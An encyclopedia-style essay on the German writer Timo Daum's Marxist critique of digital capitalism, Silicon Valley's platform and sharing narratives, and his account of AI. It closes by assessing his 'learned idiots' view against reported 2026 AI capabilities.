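# Timo Daum's critique of Silicon Valley narratives and AI hype

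## Who Timo Daum is and what he means by digital capitalism

Timo Daum (born 1967) is a German physicist, university teacher and writer who studies the digital economy using concepts from Karl Marx. His central claim is that companies such as Google, Facebook and Uber belong to a new phase of capitalism, which he calls digital capitalism. He argues that these firms profit mainly from data, algorithms and control over access to information, and less from manufacturing and selling goods. Daum earned a physics degree in 1994 and worked for almost twenty years as an IT developer, online designer and project manager, according to Werkleitz's *Timo Daum*, a profile from a German media art festival.

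He became known in Germany with *Das Kapital sind wir* ("We Are the Capital"), which the Hamburg publisher Edition Nautilus brought out in 2017. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats, chose the book from 187 entries for its 2018 political book prize. The foundation's *Das politische Buch 2018* (2018) documents the ceremony, where Justice Minister Katarina Barley gave the main speech. In a 2019 review for the librarians' journal BuB, Florian Ruhland took the prize as a sign that radical analyses of the digital economy had reached the mainstream.

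Daum then turned to artificial intelligence. In 2018 the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the party Die Linke, published his *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Crystal Ball of Artificial Intelligence"). His book *Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals* ("Capital's Artificial Intelligence") followed in March 2019. He also wrote the chapter on AI as the latest machine of digital capital in Butollo and Nuss's collection on automation, *Marx und die Roboter* (2019). Pluto Press published the collection in English as *Marx and the Robots* in February 2022.

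According to IPS Journal's *Timo Daum*, he has been a fellow in a research group on digital mobility at the Social Science Research Center Berlin since 2020. That year he wrote *Collaborative work culture or digital Taylorism?* (2020) and a book, *Agiler Kapitalismus*, both about "agile" management, the practice of developing software in short cycles with self-organising teams. In 2021 he and the political scientist Sabine Nuss edited *Die unsichtbare Hand des Plans* ("The Invisible Hand of the Plan"), on coordination and calculation in digital capitalism. The journal Soziopolis reviewed the book in *Planwirtschaft 2.0* (2021). All these texts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

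### Valorisation and the general intellect

Daum's argument relies mostly on two of Marx's ideas. One is valorisation (*Verwertung* in German), which means turning money into more money. A manufacturer starts with a sum, buys materials, machines and labour, sells the product and ends with a larger sum. Marx abbreviated this as M–C–M′, for money, commodity, more money. He argued that the increase comes from labour. Suppose an employer pays for an eight-hour day, and the worker produces value equal to the wage in five hours. The value the worker adds in the other three hours goes to the employer. Marx called this surplus value, and in his theory profit, interest and rent are all shares of it.

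Daum regards this drive as the one constant as technologies have changed. In his prize speech, which the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung printed, he compared the digital firms' search for profit with that of the East India Company. He also described Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before the US Congress and knowing that he could not change the basis of his own business. Daum blames an economic rule that binds owners as well as workers, so a better-intentioned Zuckerberg would make little difference.

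The other idea is the general intellect, Marx's phrase for society's accumulated knowledge once it becomes a direct force of production. A steam engine depends on physics that its owner did not discover, just as a search engine depends on mathematics, open technical standards and the writing of millions of strangers. In his English-language essay *Capitalism as a service*, Daum connects this idea to Marx's remark that scientific work draws on the cooperation of the living and the labour of earlier generations, but that private investors usually collect the gains.

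The phrase comes from the "Fragment on Machines" in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. There Marx imagines production so thoroughly automated that human labour hardly counts. Daum reads the passage as a thought experiment about capital's "inner frontier". The difficulty is that automation can lower the rate of profit, *s*/(*c* + *v*), where *c* is spending on machines and materials, *v* is wages and *s* is surplus value. With *c* = 80, *v* = 20 and *s* = 20, the rate is 20 per cent. If automation raises *c* to 980 while *v* and *s* stay the same, it falls to 2 per cent. With no workers at all, there is no surplus value and therefore no profit, so on this reasoning capitalism would abolish itself by automating fully.

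Daum thinks that the general intellect has triumphed, but inside capitalism and under private ownership. In the prize speech he called for machines to do every task they can, and he warned against mourning the old industrial economy, with its worship of jobs and its plundering of natural resources.

### What is new about digital capitalism

The term "digital capitalism" is older than Daum's book. Dan Schiller, an American scholar of communication, used it as a title in 1999, and the sociologist Philipp Staab recalls taking it up with Oliver Nachtwey for a journal issue in 2014. Daum gives it two meanings in the introduction to *Das Kapital sind wir*, which is available online from bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The first is an economic model of valorisation in which algorithms are the decisive means of production, data the central raw material and information the leading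 commodity. The second is a state of mind in which people accept that capitalism has no alternative and, with the same resignation, accept Silicon Valley's form of digitalisation and join its platforms.

A reader could accept that data now matter enormously to business and still doubt that billions of people use Google Maps out of resignation. Daum himself gives a simpler reason in an interview with Dietrich in *Unter Strom*. People know that apps track them, he says, and they agree because it is convenient.

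He places digital capitalism alongside two earlier phases, the Manchester capitalism of the first cotton mills and Fordism, the twentieth-century order of assembly lines and mass consumption. In much of his writing, he compares platforms to factories, algorithms to assembly lines, and data to raw material, though he is suspicious of the word "platform" itself. He also sees a new class forming, which he calls "doubly free entrepreneurs". The term adapts Marx, who called wage workers "doubly free" because they were free from serfdom and also free of any property to live on. Daum applies it to Uber drivers and freelance creatives who nominally make their own business decisions but own little except their skills and have to accept whatever terms the platform sets.

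His favourite example, though, is the search engine. Once engineers have written the program, it answers every query, a billion a day according to Daum's essay, without an employee handling any of them. The company's users and everyone else online wrote the web that the program searches. The company also stores a record of each search. The public therefore contributes both by filling the internet with content and by searching it. Daum takes this point from the media theorist Christian Fuchs, who describes both contributions as unpaid work that creates value. The owner keeps the proceeds and decides how access works. Barley read out a passage from the book about users who feed a system that would not exist without them, but who have no say in its form and no knowledge of its structure.

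The description is good, but it leaves out staff and advertisers. Daum writes that a program "only has to be written once", but engineers constantly rewrite large search engines, and others run the data centres. His own evidence also suggests this work is ongoing, since he noted in the prize speech that Amazon had overtaken the world's largest carmaker in spending on research and development. The essay does not mention advertisers, though they supply most of Google's revenue, and this omission matters when explaining where the profit comes from.

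### The quarrel with Paul Mason and Jeremy Rifkin

Daum developed these ideas partly in opposition to two writers who expected the same technology to make capitalism fade away. Paul Mason, a British journalist, argued in *PostCapitalism* (2015) that an economy based on information "cannot be a capitalist economy". Jeremy Rifkin, an American author, predicted that the internet of things, the sharing economy and freely available digital goods would lead to a "zero marginal cost society".

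Mason and Rifkin have a serious argument, which starts from marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a program costs ten million euros to write and next to nothing to copy. In a competitive market, rivals undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of a copy, and the developer never recovers the ten million. A car firm can charge for each car because each one takes steel and labour to build, but a software firm can charge for each copy only if law or technical locks stop people from making their own. Information therefore earns a profit only behind these barriers, and cheap copying keeps undermining them. Automation also weakens the link between work and income. Mason and Rifkin can also point to things that people already produce outside the market. Daum himself gives a good example, the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed at the physics laboratory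 CERN as a set of open standards that anyone may use without a licence.

Daum accepts much of Mason's argument. In a passage quoted by Ruhland in BuB, he writes that markets rest on ownership and scarcity, that digital information hardly allows either, and that marginal costs fall towards zero. He disagrees with Mason about how owners can respond. Daum thinks they can charge for access, in money or in data, instead of selling copies, as firms already do when they rent out software by the month. He calls this "capitalism as a service" and extends the idea to music, transport and housing. In 2018 he said Google and Facebook had shown that free access to the world's knowledge can coexist with a business model that draws surplus value from it.

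That answers the claim that free information must ruin profit. It is a weaker reply to a longer-term version of Mason's argument, in which an industry whose product tends to become free would be expected to defend itself with walled-off platforms. Mason sees the resulting monopolies as a temporary defence and Daum sees them as a settled new order, and a few years of profits are consistent with either view. The five winners Daum names are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, but "organising access to information" describes Google and Facebook much better than Apple, which makes its money largely by selling phones, or Amazon, which ships parcels.

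Daum's second argument is historical. The introduction available from bpb reviews more than a century of left-wing predictions that capitalism would end. At the end of the nineteenth century, Karl Kautsky and Rosa Luxemburg thought the system was running out of new markets, and Luxemburg compared revolutionaries to receivers for a bankrupt firm. Lenin called imperialism the last stage of capitalism. Ernest Mandel described "late capitalism" in the 1970s, and in the 1990s Robert Kurz saw a "casino capitalism" that was a bubble about to burst. Daum writes that all these predictions have so far proved embarrassingly wrong. He argues that capitalism "is intensifying", rather than being in crisis or turning into something else. In the English essay, he credits the remark to Jason Williamson, singer of the band Sleaford Mods.

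Repeated failed forecasts of collapse are a good reason to distrust the next one, but they don't refute it, and Daum concedes that Mason and Rifkin predict a gradual transition, not a crash. The same reasoning is grounds to distrust Daum's own forecast about jobs. He expects capital to need wage workers less and less, and he told Dietrich that permanent employment would melt like a glacier in the sun. Barley replied at the prize ceremony that people had predicted the end of work in every industrial revolution and that it had never come.

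### Are users workers?

Daum says that living labour hardly matters any more in the general intellect economy. In Marx's theory, living labour is the source of surplus value, so Daum has to explain where surplus value now comes from. He gives two answers that are hard to reconcile.

According to Ruhland's summary in BuB, Daum attributes profit in digital capitalism to knowledge and innovation. Knowledge acts as a productive force, and innovation becomes constant rather than occasional. For Marx, a firm that produces more cheaply than its rivals earns an extra profit until they catch up. Daum argues that a firm that never stops innovating earns this extra profit continuously. This explains well why one company stays ahead, but it is less able to explain profit across a whole economy, because extra profit by definition requires an advantage over other firms, which not every firm can have.

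The other answer is that users do the work. Daum told Dietrich that Facebook's users are both something like customers and "unpaid workers", because they supply the data from which the platform earns its money. In the prize speech he spoke of unpaid attention work in the factories of user-generated content. On this view, platforms still depend on labour, but it comes from users they don't employ.

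The claim that users produce surplus value when they search online is hard to defend within Marx's own theory. A worker sells labour power for a wage, the employer directs the work, and surplus value is the value the work adds minus the wage. Someone searching for a train time has sold nothing and has no employer, and there is no wage to measure a surplus against. Marx did not think that all unpaid work produced value for capital. Besides, Google's money comes from advertisers. A shoe company pays Google out of what it earned by selling shoes, so on a strict reading the surplus value arose where people made the shoes. Google takes a share of it because it owns the place where the customers are, much as a landlord takes a share of a shop's earnings.

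Staab is the most useful opponent here because he also uses the term digital capitalism but explains its profits quite differently. In his book *Digitaler Kapitalismus* (2019), he describes the leading companies as traders, not producers. They own whole markets, which he calls proprietary markets, and collect monopoly rents from everyone who has to do business there. This works even if users create no value. The educationalist Daniel Burghardt raises a different objection. In *OK User*, a December 2025 paper on memes and the attention economy, he argues that immaterial goods have come to supplement capital and labour, not replace them.

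Daum's later writing leans towards Staab's picture, whether or not he meant it to. His 2018 paper on AI follows the economist Nick Srnicek in treating data as a raw material, and likens it to iron ore that algorithms have to refine. In that comparison, users' activity on the platforms is the source of the ore rather than exploited labour. The same paper describes the big digital firms as owners of infrastructure who earn from the transactions on it, which is close to a definition of rent.

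Google's accounts cannot show which theory is right, since both predict a very profitable Google. The theories differ over the economy as a whole. If users create value, an extra hour of scrolling adds to the total surplus from which all profits come. But if platforms collect rent, that hour only helps to move existing surplus to Google from advertisers such as a shoe company, and digital capitalism depends on the surplus that older capitalism produces. Daum's "new phase" would then be much less self-sufficient than he suggests. The remedy would also change, because unpaid workers have a claim to wages, while the usual answers to a monopoly rent are taxation, competition law or public ownership. The rent theory seems to fit advertising platforms better. Uber's drivers, however, do paid work on the company's terms, which can be called exploitation in Marx's original sense.

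Generative AI has since added a case that fits neither the description of users as workers nor that of users as tenants. In *Undead Digital Labor and the General Intellect*, Terranova and de Zeeuw discuss how AI companies took text from the public web to train tools such as ChatGPT. Many of its writers had never used the companies' products, and much of the text was online years before those products existed.

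## How Silicon Valley describes itself, and what Daum says this hides

Google, Uber and Airbnb say that they run open platforms, improve the world and help people share. They don't describe themselves as landlords or as employers of unpaid labour, whichever theory of their profits is right. Daum treats these companies' self-descriptions as ideology, meaning beliefs that make an existing economic order look natural or neutral, whether or not the people who spread them are sincere.

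### The open, neutral platform

In computing, a platform is a programmable base on which other people can write and run software. In his 2018 paper on AI, Daum cites the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who had noticed by 2010 that the word had drifted from this strict meaning. Companies that called themselves platforms were promising users a place where anyone could take part, advertisers a large space for linking products to popular content, and regulators a fair and neutral channel for other people's activity. These promises are hard to reconcile, since advertisers pay to be more visible than everyone else.

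Daum thinks the platform metaphor hides more than it explains, because these services are neither open nor flat. Their owners decide who may enter and on what terms. He prefers to compare the services to the shopping arcades described by the critic Walter Benjamin, which feel like public streets but are on private property. He also quotes the columnist Sascha Lobo, who observed that the internet was supposed to get rid of middlemen, but they are now more powerful than ever and disguised as platforms.

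Companies can use the claim to be neutral to limit their legal obligations. Daum notes that Google and Facebook present themselves as "mere intermediaries" in disputes over labour law and data protection. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints and an employer owes its staff sick pay, while an intermediary usually has far fewer obligations. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber provided a transport service because it had decisive influence over the conditions of the ride. But the claim is sometimes right, and in 2019 the same court accepted that Airbnb was an intermediary because hosts set their own prices and could find guests without it. How neutral a company is therefore depends on what it controls, which can't be inferred from the word "platform".

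Daum also told Dietrich that algorithms are obviously not neutral, because they serve the companies that run them. Social networks make people feel that they have to be active all the time, and what they say doesn't matter as long as they keep producing data. The company is neutral in a sense, since it may not care whether someone posts a wedding photo or a conspiracy theory, but it does care which of them keeps people posting.

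### Improving the world

Google says it aims to organise the world's information and make it accessible and useful to everyone. In the introduction available from bpb, Daum imagines telling Marx about this, and about Facebook, where the whole world can exchange ideas for free. Daum writes that Marx would be delighted until he learned that both were profit-seeking companies.

The 2017 book has a chapter called "Weltverbesserung™ Inc." ("World Improvement™ Inc."), and the trademark sign suggests Daum's skepticism. An English synopsis, uklitag's *We are Capital*, begins with the question of what happens when corporations put humanity's challenges on their agenda. Daum's most detailed example is transport, the subject of his book *Das Auto im digitalen Kapitalismus* (2019). Uber, Tesla and Google were offering electric, shared and self-driving vehicles. Asked whether their plans would lead to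 sustainable transport, he answered "by no means", according to press material from the publisher oekom. One reason to agree is that a company paid per trip gains when people travel more and has little to gain when they walk instead.

A mission statement of this kind names a public purpose but leaves out the paying customer. It therefore also leaves out that the company's choice of which of humanity's problems to work on depends a lot on whether anyone will pay for the solution.

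Shareholders benefit if the public believes in the mission, though they are a wider group than the word "capital" suggests. In his 2017 keynote *Silicon Valley oder die Zukunft des digitalen Kapitalismus*, Morozov pointed out that Norway's state fund owned so much of the American technology industry that many Norwegians profited from its success. The mission also matters inside the companies. Liu's *Silicon Inquiry*, which draws on her time as a Google developer and start-up founder, describes Silicon Valley as a moral trap for its well-paid workers, many of whom still think they are the good guys. This belief presumably makes engineers easier to recruit and keep, but it can also cause trouble for management. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it.

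### Sharing, with Uber and Airbnb

In *Teilen statt besitzen* ("Sharing Instead of Owning"), Daum (2019) quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as hoping that people would give up their cars, though a few might keep one for weekend outings, as others keep a horse. Daum has some sympathy with this, and told Dietrich that making better use of existing cars was an improvement on building more of them to stand idle in cities.

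Daum objects to what Uber would eventually control. Khosrowshahi wanted it to become "the Amazon of mobility", selling bus tickets and hire cars as well as its own rides. According to Daum, Uber wanted the customer profiles, timetables, route planning and bookings, but had no wish to operate all this transport itself. It would use venture capital to drive out competitors and recover its losses afterwards. Carmakers would then become suppliers of hardware, drivers would wait for an algorithm to assign them a fare, and passengers would provide data and pay whatever Uber charged. This isn't sharing in the ordinary sense, because passengers pay for rides, drivers work to provide them and Uber takes a cut.

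Daum also counts passengers among the losers, though this is less obvious. Uber reported its first annual operating profit as a listed company only for 2023. While it was losing money, investors were in effect paying for part of people's journeys. Uber can recover that money from passengers only if it keeps rivals out, which is harder because drivers can easily use two apps at once.

Airbnb often harms people who don't use it. At the 2018 prize ceremony, documented by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Barley recalled renting rooms in private flats as a young backpacker. In some Berlin streets, she said, ordinary flats had since effectively become hotels, competing with real hotels whose staff had social protection. Daum called Airbnb's records the world's largest dataset on urban housing. In a passage that Ruhland quotes in BuB (2019), he proposes giving anonymised data to cities, researchers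 and civic groups as freely as a public library lends a new book. Cities need this data to work out how many flats they have lost to tourism.

The language of sharing seems to have helped with regulators too. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's summary of their 2019 book, the communication scholar Jacob Matthews and colleagues argue that talk of community and trust between peers obscured what the companies were doing and helped delay regulation, while the platforms became economically and politically powerful. In 2020 Uber and Lyft funded a Californian ballot initiative that let them treat drivers as independent contractors, with fewer benefits. They framed it as a civil rights issue and won, as the hosts of the radio programme Philosophy Talk recount in *The Rhetoric of Big Tech*.

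Daum concludes that parts of platform capitalism could serve emancipation, and he doesn't want to abolish the technology. He mentions Anne Hidalgo, who planned shared transport as a public service when she was mayor of Paris.

### Inevitability

In the introduction available from bpb, Daum traces the resignation in his definition of digital capitalism back to Margaret Thatcher's "There is no alternative", which the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder later repeated. He thinks Californian digitisation now has the same standing as the market and adds, as a joke for German readers, that neither ox nor ass can stop it. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, used that line about socialism in August 1989, less than three months before the Berlin Wall fell.

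If people think a development is unstoppable, they stop asking who decided on it. This suits the companies already in the lead, because a government that believes it can't regulate them is unlikely to try. Barley said in her speech that she was shaken by an interview in which someone from the European Commission suggested that politicians would have to accept that the internet giants could no longer be fully regulated.

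Barley had a good counterexample to the idea that regulation is hopeless. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was about to raise the maximum fine from €300,000 under existing German law to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, which she put at up to €1.6 billion for Facebook. Facebook's leaders promised to apply the European rules worldwide. A few days later, according to Barley, the company transferred responsibility for its non-European users' data to the United States, beyond the reach of European courts. It probably would not have done this if regulation had no effect.

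Daum is a little fatalistic himself. He told Dietrich that there was no going back to before big data and comprehensive real-time surveillance, and that the open question was who should control the data. This concedes too much, since a company or a public body can also decide not to collect some data. Similar fatalism often accompanies forecasts of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

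### How a story can serve capital without a plot

Daum does not think that anyone planned all this. In his prize speech he borrowed a story from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In the 1860s, as Daum tells it, New England lost its whaling fleet off Point Barrow, and Boston money moved from the sea to the American West. This westward movement reached its geographical limit on the beaches of California. A century later, capital expanded from there into cyberspace, accompanied by hippie culture, hostility to the state and faith in the liberating power of computers. He says that no individuals decided on either move, and he calls the movement "blind" and its protagonists driven.

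The history is somewhat imprecise. The great loss of whaling ships near Point Barrow, on Alaska's Arctic coast, came in 1871, when ice trapped them and petroleum was already replacing whale oil. But the rise of petroleum supports Daum's argument better than the shipwrecks do, because it made whaling a worse investment even for owners whose ships came home.

He then applied the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, calling him a "personification of economic categories". The phrase comes from the preface to *Capital*, where Marx explains that he treats capitalists as occupants of an economic role and doesn't hold them individually responsible for relations they did not create. Zuckerberg is an awkward example because he controls most of the votes in his company, so other shareholders can't dismiss him. He later spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many of them complained. A hired chief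 executive would have had less freedom. But advertising paid for the experiment, and Zuckerberg was freer to decide how to spend the profits than to stop making them.

The speech implies a mechanism by which stories spread, though Daum doesn't set it out step by step. Suppose ten founders start companies that offer car rides. Five see their companies as taxi firms, so they buy licences and employ drivers. The other five sincerely believe they have written software for connecting people, so they do neither. Their rides are cheaper and attract more passengers, and investors notice the growth. City officials aren't sure that taxi law covers an app, so they leave these companies alone. After a few years, nearly all the surviving companies call themselves platforms and new founders copy them, without anyone having lied or coordinated.

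Sincerity can even be an advantage. The sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello proposed that a specific "spirit" sustains each phase of capitalism. Some scholars have identified the spirit of digital capitalism with "solutionism", Morozov's term for the belief that social problems have technical fixes, while Reitz and Draheim suggest an alternative in *Solutionismus, Transparenz oder kollektiver Narzissmus?*. On any version of the proposal, people who believe in what they are doing work harder and persuade others more easily than cynics would.

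### What would count as evidence

If Daum's explanation fits both sincere and cynical stories, it is hard to say what would count against it. A fair test needs stories that are useful but neither true nor believed, or true and believed but not useful.

Facebook, for example, has described itself in incompatible ways to different audiences. In April 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that he considered it a technology company. A few months later its lawyers argued in a California court that it was making a publisher's decisions, which free-speech law protected. Lawyers argue whatever helps their client, which is more or less what Daum's explanation predicts.

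Another test is whether companies drop a story when it is no longer profitable, even though it is no less true. The journalist Jacob Silverman thinks this has happened to the story about improving the world. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *In Silicon Valley, pure capitalism rules again*, he describes technology chiefs shedding their moral pretensions and returning to profit and political influence with "almost a sense of relief". The critic Paris Marx discussed the same change in a 2025 interview with Nguyen, after the heads of the largest companies had backed Donald Trump. The interview's title, *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*, suggests he thinks there was little good to lose.

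In *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Straight White American Jesus*, the Stanford scholar Adrian Daub (not to be confused with Daum) offers a rival explanation. He attributes the turn to a small group of billionaires such as Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He thinks they moved right in a backlash against social pressure after the pandemic and demands for accountability from movements such as MeToo. If he is right, personal resentment was a major cause. But hired managers with no such grievance should have moved right as well if the cause was commercial pressure. Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai did attend Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which fits the commercial explanation but is weak evidence for it, because attending a ceremony takes little commitment. The two explanations may apply to different people.

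Wikipedia, which has no shareholders and relies mainly on donations, has promised free knowledge for everyone since 2001. Stories about openness can therefore survive without serving capital, so Daum's explanation has to be narrower. It might explain why the companies that dominate the internet tell a version of these stories that doesn't mention private ownership.

People may repeat Silicon Valley's stories about itself because their own experience confirms them, as when they use Google to find a street. This explanation is the hardest to rule out, because Daum himself thinks the stories are partly true. He writes that email, messaging and maps are now free, good and available to everyone, that satellite navigation used to be reserved for the military, and that smartphones have become indispensable to refugees. He also says that the resulting gain in productivity is immense and missing from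 GDP. In the prize speech he granted that Google and Facebook had kept the promises of cyberspace.

Daum's claim is therefore best understood as one about omission. Google can truthfully say that it makes information accessible without mentioning what it records or who keeps the money. The selection mechanism also suggests that companies will describe their services fairly accurately but be much less forthcoming about the terms. Users notice at once if a map is wrong, so a company that boasts about a bad map loses customers. But they can't easily check where their location data go or how an app calculates a driver's pay.

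Even a serious omission doesn't prove that users get a bad deal. To show that, Daum would need a realistic alternative for comparison, and he admitted to Dietrich that most non-commercial social networks had failed or remained insignificant. His best example was a public bicycle-hire scheme, which is much easier for a city to run than a search engine. Barcelona used data from its own scheme to plan traffic, while Berlin left bicycle hire to private firms and learned nothing from it.

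## What Daum says AI is, and how his account has held up

Daum set out his account of AI in the paper of late 2018, a few months before his book on the subject. He writes that when people talk about AI, they nearly always mean machine learning, a way of building software by fitting it to data instead of writing every rule by hand. A programmer might write a rule that blocks every email containing the word "lottery". With machine learning, engineers supply thousands of emails that people have labeled as spam or harmless, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels.

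Daum contrasts this with classical AI research, whose goal was to build thinking machines that resembled people. The goals of machine learning are more mundane, such as recognising a face in a photo or analysing and generating speech. Borrowing from the AI researcher Pat Langley, he calls its systems "learned idiots" (*gelehrte Idioten*), gifted in one field and useless outside it.

He sums up the economics in a formula: lots of data plus AI algorithms equals profitable business models. Users' data improve a service, which attracts more use and so produces more data. Daum takes an example from the researchers Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, in which the buyer of a voice assistant is more than a customer. Her spoken commands become training material, her corrections are unpaid work on the product, and the company can sell a profile of her to advertisers.

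In the same paper, Daum still ranks AI among the most powerful tools humanity has produced and says it now works very well. He complains that the world's best scientists, with much of the general intellect at their disposal, work mainly on finding out what people will buy next. He objects to what companies use AI for and to who owns it, so he calls for a public research institution.

### AI as an assembly line

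Daum compares AI to the assembly line, which he says was both a way to rationalise production and an instrument of power in the factory. Henry Ford's moving line saved time by bringing the car to the worker. It also set the pace, so foremen no longer had to urge anyone on. Daum thinks AI similarly helps companies exploit users' free labour more efficiently and monitor their digital workforce. For example, a delivery app saves time by giving each order to the nearest rider, and the company can use the same location data to see how long the rider stopped for a cigarette.

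The comparison works well for delivery riders, but it doesn't explain why AI takes the form it does. *Vectors for Workers*, a prize lecture by the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025), offers a useful way to describe this gap. It sorts theories of automation into four groups according to whether they start from social conflict, the division of labour, measurement or value. Value theories explain automation as part of an economic process, and they "usually remain agnostic to its design". One of his examples is Andreas Malm's history of steam power, which argues that British mill owners chose steam over water, although steam was neither cheaper nor more productive, because it let them move their factories to towns and impose regular hours on the workers there. This explains why steam replaced water, but it explains little about how anyone came to build a steam engine.

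Pasquinelli doesn't discuss Daum in the lecture, but Daum's formula of data plus algorithms fits the description of a value theory. Pasquinelli puts more weight on labour. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a calculating engine around a method that the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had used to divide the calculation of logarithm tables among people. On this view, the machine imitated an existing organisation of work. Pasquinelli also traces neural networks partly to intelligence testing, because the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used its statistical techniques to design an early network in the 1950s.

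One of Daum's examples suggests why design matters. He cites the iPhone's ability to find every photo of the same person, along with Facebook's face recognition, and says that the pictures are on the companies' servers. But Apple does this analysis on the phone, while Facebook did it on its servers until it shut the system down in 2021. This difference matters for surveillance, and a general drive for profit can't explain it, since both companies have one. Daum could reply that Apple sells phones and Facebook sells advertising. That is probably right, but it explains the difference by two particular business models and depends little on "capital" as such.

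### Can Netflix foresee four choices in five?

Daum uses Netflix to show the economic importance of machine learning. He writes that the company sorts its films and series into 2,000 categories, records the viewing habits of 250 million accounts and feeds all this into a self-learning algorithm. Netflix had already recommended 80 per cent of the content that users watched. Daum infers that in four cases out of five the company can predict what people will watch before they know it themselves.

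Netflix researchers still use the 80 per cent figure. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, apply it to the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026, though they take the percentage from a 2015 article. They define "recommendations" as the many titles on a user's homepage. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, and that most viewing from recommendations starts in a block of 100 titles, arranged in ten rows of ten.

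Suppose a viewer picks something from that block on 80 evenings out of 100. To forecast her choice, Netflix would have to name one title in advance. If all 100 titles were equally likely, it would be right on less than one of those evenings on average. If it always named a title that accounted for a tenth of her choices from the block, it would be right on eight. The share of recommended viewing is 80 per cent in both cases. If the homepage listed all 7,000 titles, that share would rise to 100 per cent without Netflix predicting anything.

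The figure also measures viewing hours, while Daum is talking about choices. If someone watches a ten-hour series she found on the homepage and a two-hour film she searched for, recommendations account for half of her choices but 83 per cent of her hours.

Still, the algorithm is clearly doing something. A hundred titles are about 1.4 per cent of the catalogue, so a random block that didn't influence viewers would contain about 1.4 per cent of their choices on average. Either Netflix is good at predicting what viewers will want, or people watch these titles because they are in the block, and probably both are true.

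Daum's inference is open to the charge of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims about its technology and only calls the results bad. His sentence about four choices in five could have served as Netflix marketing. The term "criti-hype" comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, according to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. According to Umbau's 2023 essay *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, Vinsel used Shoshana Zuboff's work as an example. Daum's paper relies on Zuboff for the idea that companies turn behavioural data into "prediction products" and trade them.

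Another of Vinsel's complaints applies much less to Daum. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 text in which Vinsel criticises scholars for studying the latest hyped technology, which few people use yet, instead of things that already do harm. Daum mostly wrote about services that hundreds of millions of people were using.

His best reply would be to give up the forecast and keep the criticism. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning and steering. A company learns when it finds patterns that exist anyway, and it steers when its predictions change what people do. If Netflix predicts that someone will like a thriller and puts it at the top of her page, and she watches it because it is there, the prediction has helped to make itself true. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of a company's ability to steer people. A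 company with little of this power can do no better than fit its predictions to the behaviour it observes. A monopoly can push people towards behaviour it prefers, especially if it can treat each user differently. Competition and outside options weaken this power. This suits Daum's argument rather well, because the power comes from controlling the page and doesn't require knowing what users think.

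How much Netflix steers its viewers is an empirical question, and the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure it. Guo and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, explain that raw view counts combine the effects of a film's quality, the algorithm, the way the page presents the film and the size of the audience it reaches. They say one has to estimate what would have happened without a particular title or decision by the algorithm.

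Zielnicki and colleagues made estimates of this kind with a statistical model of two million American users, which they checked against a randomised experiment. The chance that a user watches anything on a given day would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix replaced its personalised recommendations with random ones, and by 12 per cent if it showed everyone the same list of the most popular titles. Most viewing would therefore continue without personalisation, though the researchers think the real losses would be larger because users would come to trust the page less.

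The same study makes it possible to roughly separate learning from steering. Suppose a title gets 100 more viewings from the people Netflix recommends it to than from an equally large group of average users who don't see it recommended. About 51 of the 100 come from tastes the first group already had. Another 42 come from these people responding more strongly to the recommendation than average users would, and 7 come from the effect that displaying the title would have on anyone. Recommending the title therefore causes roughly half of the difference. Netflix staff and a paid contractor made these estimates and had some interest in finding that the system works, but the estimates are much better evidence than the percentage Daum used.

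Even small effects are worth money at this scale. In an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen Netflix algorithm with one that Netflix kept improving for 60 days. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent. An increase of that size on 97 billion hours would be about 360 million hours. Daum's claim that machine learning had become an economic factor can therefore hold even if Netflix doesn't predict four choices in five.

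### "Learned idiots" in 2026

The description of AI as a set of learned idiots was fair in 2018. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go and could do nothing else. In February 2019, a month before Daum's book appeared, OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word in a text. But it could also translate and summarise a little.

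Daum's description is now wrong. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude models also write software. Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Claude is a general-purpose product that people also use to draft letters.

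The idea of AI as an idiot with a single gift is still partly right, because these systems are uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. But a system that is excellent at one part of a job and mediocre at another is still far from fitting that description.

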